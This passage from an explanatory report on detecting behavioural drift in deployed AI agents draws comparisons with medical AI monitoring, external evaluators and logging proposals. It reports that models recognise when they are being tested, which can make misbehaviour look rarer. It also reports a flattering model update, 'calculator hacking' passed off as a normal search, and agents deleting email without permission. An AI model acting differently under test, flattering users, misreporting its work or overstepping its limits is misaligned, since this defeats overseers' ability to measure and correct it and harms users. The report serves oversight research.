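Grading standards also change. OpenAI's severity level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". As people get used to agents, they will anticipate more, so the same act could move to a lower level without any change in the agent, which is a form of annotation shift. OpenAI warns that its policies and graders evolve, and that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. If someone combined the published scores in one chart,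 an apparent change in the models could be due to a change in grading.

However, detecting drift depends more on consistent labels than on correct ones. Suppose raters catch 80% of flattering answers and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If the true share of flattering answers doubles from 10% to 20%, the flagged share rises from 17% to 24%. The errors make the change look smaller but don't hide it, as long as the raters' error rates stay the same.

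To keep those habits from distorting the trend, a developer can store old answers, mix them with new ones and have the same people grade them all without knowing the dates. When the rules change, the developer can regrade the old answers under the new rules. This would show whether flattery had increased, but not how much is acceptable.

### Models can recognize a test

A mammography model gives an image the same score whether or not the model is being evaluated. Developers' own reports show that it is no longer safe to assume language models behave the same way in both situations.

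Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from one set of extreme scenarios because the model showed many clear signs of recognizing them as tests. The company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

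The problem persisted in September 2026, when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

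A model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues studied this in GPT-5.2 by asking separate copies of the model to label complete transcripts as tests or real use, and by checking whether the original reasoning mentioned an alignment test. In the table, scheming means pursuing hidden goals, and reward hacking means gaming the measure of success.

| Source of the transcript | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
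|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% |

The copies relied largely on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations they mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Developers could remove some of these clues. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models can identify a given benchmark, which could help developers decide which tests to replace.

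A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But OpenAI's alignment blog reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so a developer can't assume it is zero.

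Drift is hardest to monitor when each new version of an agent recognizes more of the tests. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits in 10% of tasks, but in only 2% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 8.4%. If a new version recognizes 50%, the measured rate falls to 6%, and the agent seems to have improved by more than a quarter although it behaves exactly as before with real users.

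OpenAI tried to rule out this explanation for GPT-6 Astra's better results by leaving out every task on which either model's reasoning had shown awareness of a test. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, but it can't exclude cases in which a model recognized the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The strongest reply is to measure behaviour in real use. Replaying real requests comes close to this for chat. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones. Replay seems to work less well for agents, whose files and tools the developer must simulate. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed Codex tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, although these sessions came from a mixture of models.

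Measuring real use intrudes on privacy, and the limits that protect privacy leave gaps in the data. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API customers and Codex. Those exclusions remove much of the work that people give to agents.

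The researchers studied agents using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff, who are unusual users. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI's workers had at least five agents running at once at some point in a week, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran two at once.

A developer can also make data access a condition of service. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Claude Fable 5. A law firm or hospital might not be able to accept that. Software that classifies conversations and releases only totals, as in the Codex usage study, exposes less customer data. But no one can check whether the classifications are correct without reading the conversations.

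### The model changes too, for everyone at once

The Grampian team could rule out a change in Mia, but with agents, the model and the requests often change together. The ChatGPT study covered four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. But for the categories that changed most, switching models made the larger difference. They could not separate the effects of changes in users' requests from those of changes OpenAI had made to the model's instructions.

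A developer can separate the effect of a model update from the effect of changing requests by running the old version on new requests. Suppose the old version oversteps on 4% of March's requests and 6% of June's, while the new version oversteps on 5% of June's. Harder requests added 2 points and the new version removed 1, so customers see a rise from 4% to 5%. This comparison works only if the old version is still available and unchanged. OpenAI says its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so a model's name alone may not identify the version tested.

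Many customers also share one version of a model, so a developer can replace it for everyone overnight, whereas a mammography update reaches a clinic's machines one by one. In Grampian, the team could compare the updated machines with the one that kept the old software, and with the human readers. If every customer switches at once, nobody is left on the old version for comparison. A gradual rollout provides a comparison group if the developer chooses the first customers at random.

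When many customers use the same version of an agent, a fault can be much easier to detect if someone pools their data. Suppose an update doubles the rate of unauthorized deletions from 1 to 2 per 10,000 tasks. Detecting that change takes about 235,000 tasks from before the update and another 235,000 from after it. A customer running 200 tasks a day would need more than three years to collect the tasks from after the update, while a developer pooling data from 1,000 such customers would need little more than a day.

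Pooling also limits the harm. The update causes about 24 extra deletions in the 235,000 tasks needed to gather enough evidence. That is the total across all customers if the developer checks their tasks together, but if all 1,000 customers monitor their agents separately, each suffers about 24, for a total of roughly 23,500.

Users can find some shared faults without a developer's help. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was so common and visible that complaints revealed it within days. Calculator hacking, by contrast, occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so someone who sent 20 messages a day would encounter it about once every five months. That person would probably not notice, because the model behaved as if it had done a normal search.

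A pooled average can still hide a fault that affects only some customers, as Anthropic's routing fault did. A detected fault also keeps causing harm until the developer fixes it. If the developer in the example took four days after detection to withdraw the update, its customers would suffer about 80 more deletions.

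## Who monitors deployed agents, and what could be copied from medicine?

A developer can pool tasks from all its customers, so it has the best chance of detecting behavioural drift. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's main checks: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI designs these checks, runs them and decides which results to publish. A radiology AI company is in a similar position once its product is on sale, but the FDA has to clear the product first, and no regulator does this for general-purpose agents.

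Business customers can also monitor their own agents. They know what they asked for, and they can record every request and reply. But they can't see changes on the developer's servers, and most run too few tasks to measure rare faults.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them, according to the pledge as quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, according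 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. Anthropic did have a veto over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing.

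It can still require extensive redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence was missing, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence.

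Gyges, who wrote before Anthropic announced the terms, argued that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The evaluators' right to publish without a veto answers part of this objection. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, could presumably remove the evaluators.

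OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to work covertly against their developers. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
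- Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It also plans another test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The access is narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as "not comparable" to an employee's and says Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments, according to NPR's *OpenAI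 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms are still better than those in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), under which outside testers needed the company's approval to publish.

None of the four OpenAI assessments is meant to measure how an agent changes after release. OpenAI's announcement limits the first assessments to models "during training and internal use". Transluce will publish findings about released models, but six weeks is too short to reveal slow drift, and the main question is whether the tests are any good. Anthropic says it aims to let evaluators report on "the risks involved in building our models". Amodei's pledge on incidents could cover a fault in a released product, but only if someone noticed the fault first.

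Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late for some of the most serious risks, which can arise while a company uses a model internally. That seems right, but it moves outside testing earlier, while the version customers use keeps changing after release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This exercise could be a starting point for monitoring deployed agents. If METR repeated it with the same tasks and grading, it could measure change over time. METR could also apply the same approach to the versions that customers use.

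### European duties and American advice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them, though developers can also show compliance by other means. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission is to begin enforcing them a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's powers include requesting information and recalling a model.

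According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that sign the code commit to monitoring their models after release and to tracking and reporting incidents. The code also sets deadlines for incident reports, for example when a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy organization. But the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

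These duties concern severe risks, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that gradually ignored more of its instructions unless someone could link the change to serious harm. The FDA's event reports have the same weakness.

*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a literature review and three workshops that NIST held with practitioners in 2025. It divides monitoring into six subjects, which RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects. The difficulties will be familiar from radiology. According to a summary by the consultancy Iason, they include detecting drift, finding reliable correct answers and piecing together logs from separate systems.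 Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, which the survey can't provide because it is a list of open questions.

### Notice of changes and the right to wait

Advance notice of the mammography software updates in Grampian would have saved researchers from reconstructing their dates afterwards. A right to keep the old version would have helped the radiologists in Cleveland who distrusted their updated calcium tool.

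An equivalent rule for agents would require the developer to announce a change, describe it and let customers stay on the previous version for a fixed period. Developers already offer something similar when they sell access to dated versions of a model. But an agent's behaviour can change even when the model's weights don't, as the decline of Claude Code in 2026 showed. The developer would also have to preserve the instructions, settings and surrounding software.

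Keeping old versions running costs money. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight chips at $3 an hour each. Running it for a year would cost about $210,000, even if hardly anyone used it. A developer that released a version every month and kept each for a year would have twelve copies running, at about $2.5 million a year. A large company could afford that, but it would also need engineers to fix security flaws in all twelve.

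The stronger objection is that a strict 30-day notice period would have delayed the fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o update by a month, so urgent fixes would need an exception. Customers who had chosen to stay on the faulty version would also have kept its faults. A rule that covered only important changes might not have applied to that update, because OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle.

### Change plans agreed beforehand

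The FDA's change control plans let manufacturers make planned improvements without a new submission for each one. The plans are less reliable at protecting patients, since the Cleveland update was made under one.

A plan for an agent could list the kinds of change the developer expects to make, the tests for each kind, and the result that would require the developer to undo the change. The choice of tests matters most. A plan based on Anthropic's original tests would have allowed the instruction that shortened Claude's text and made its code worse.

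Running 10,000 test tasks at 50 cents each to look for a rise in a rare fault would cost a developer $5,000 per change, or $500,000 a year for 100 changes. Time may be a tighter limit than money if each test takes hours and engineers want to release several changes a week. A developer could run the full set only for changes to weights, permissions and memory, but it might then miss a harmful change that looks minor, as the text-length instruction did.

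Someone also has to agree to the plan. The EU's AI Office could plausibly do this, because developers that follow the code must send it a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market. They could attach a change plan to that report. The office would have to keep the plan confidential, since it would interest competitors.

### Registries that compare customers

Radiology registries can pool enough cases to reveal a fault that one clinic could not measure alone. Their usual weakness is low participation. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) note in *A global log for medical AI* that a 2009 US law spread the use of electronic health records, yet in 2015, 96% of hospitals either claimed an exclusion from specialized public health registries or did not report to them.

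Agent developers already hold much of the data that a registry would pool, so its main benefit would be independence from them. A registry could also compare results from the same model across the services that offer it. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 barely affected customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service. If they and Anthropic's direct customers had both reported their results, the difference would have pointed to the servers as the source of the problem.

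The developer would pay little for this directly, but it might lose sales if its figures looked worse than a rival's. Some of that loss could be unfair, because customers who give an agent harder tasks will see more faults. The registry would need common definitions and fixed task categories before it could rank developers.

Companies will also hesitate to share records of their work, but a registry can often work with totals alone. Suppose three companies have 4, 7 and 1 unauthorized deletions. They first agree on secret numbers that add up to zero, such as 50, −20 and −30. Each company adds one of these to its count, so they report 54, −13 and −29. The registry adds the reports and gets the correct total, 12, without learning any company's count. This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation, one of the methods that Noori and colleagues suggest for hospitals. However, the registry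 can't use it to inspect a suspicious case.

### MedLog and a record of each use

Registries need comparable records, and medicine has no standard way to log its use of AI. Noori and colleagues propose one called MedLog, modelled on syslog, the protocol that computers use to report events to a central server. Each time a person or program runs a model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields. The right-hand column applies these fields to an invented agent that sorts email.

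| Field | What it could hold for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Header | The time, and a number linking this step to the rest of the task |
| Model | Its name and exact version |
| User | The employee or program that started the task |
| Target | The mailbox |
| Inputs | The instructions and the emails the model read |
| Internal artifacts | Its reasoning and any summary of earlier steps |
| Outputs | The message that tells the employee what it has done |
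| Outcomes | The emails missing afterwards |
| Feedback | The employee's complaint |

If the agent deleted emails without permission, the summary in the sixth field could show whether the agent had lost the instruction to wait. The version in the second field would show whether such cases had become more common since an update.

The researchers tried MedLog in four hospital systems. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, it exposed a fault in a model that predicts organ failure. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk of circulatory failure fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The model was apparently treating a lack of recent laboratory tests as a sign that doctors weren't worried. Evaluations before deployment had found only a minor effect because they excluded times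 when key measurements were missing.

The Bern team also ran a CUSUM chart on the gap in AUC between men and women. It briefly crossed the warning limit and then fell, probably because some of the 18-day periods contained few patients. During severe weather in New York, the AUC of a model that predicts missed appointments fell by up to 0.084 from its average of 0.646. Both pilots show that logs can be used to detect changes in performance, but neither detected a lasting decline.

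The clearest case of drift comes from Clalit Health Services in Israel, where Clalit's own monitoring system, not MedLog, detected it. Clalit uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. One of the model's 48 inputs is the patient's latest level of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in blood. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH testing kit. The monitoring system flagged a shift in the LDH values in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

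This is close to acquisition shift, because the measurement changed while the patients stayed the same. The laboratory's switch happened all at once, but the values the model received drifted apart gradually over the next 18 months, presumably because a patient's stored value changed only at the next blood test. A notice from the laboratory could have alerted the model's team months before the alarm did.

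Noori and colleagues simulated what would have happened without a correction. After 18 months, the predicted risk would have moved by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. These effects are small because LDH contributes little to this model's predictions. The case shows that monitoring inputs can catch a real shift early, but not that the shift would have harmed anyone.

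No one has tested whether such logging works as well for agents. One of the pilots, in San Diego, recorded 3,766 calls to a language model that helps report on sepsis care, and found no sign of data shift in three months. The researchers list agents as a subject for future work.

A customer could start without the developer's help by placing a program between its own software and the model to copy every call. Storage is a larger problem than in radiology, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times per task and send much of the same text each time. If a task takes 200 calls averaging 200 kilobytes each, a full copy needs 40 megabytes, or 8 gigabytes a day at 200 tasks a day. Storing each piece of text once and pointing to it afterwards could cut this to about 80 megabytes a day, if the final history of each task is 400 kilobytes. Logging needn't slow the agent down, since the software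 can write the record in the background.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a complete record of an agent's work may contain a company's emails, passwords and customer files. Keeping only the suspicious cases would reduce the exposure, but Noori and colleagues warn that those records could miss slow failures in ordinary cases. A random sample would avoid that bias. Developers also have reason to object, because a competitor could use large numbers of inputs, outputs and reasoning traces to imitate a model. They could leave the reasoning out of customers' logs. Customers could still count unauthorized deletions, but an investigator might be unable to tell why the agent made them.
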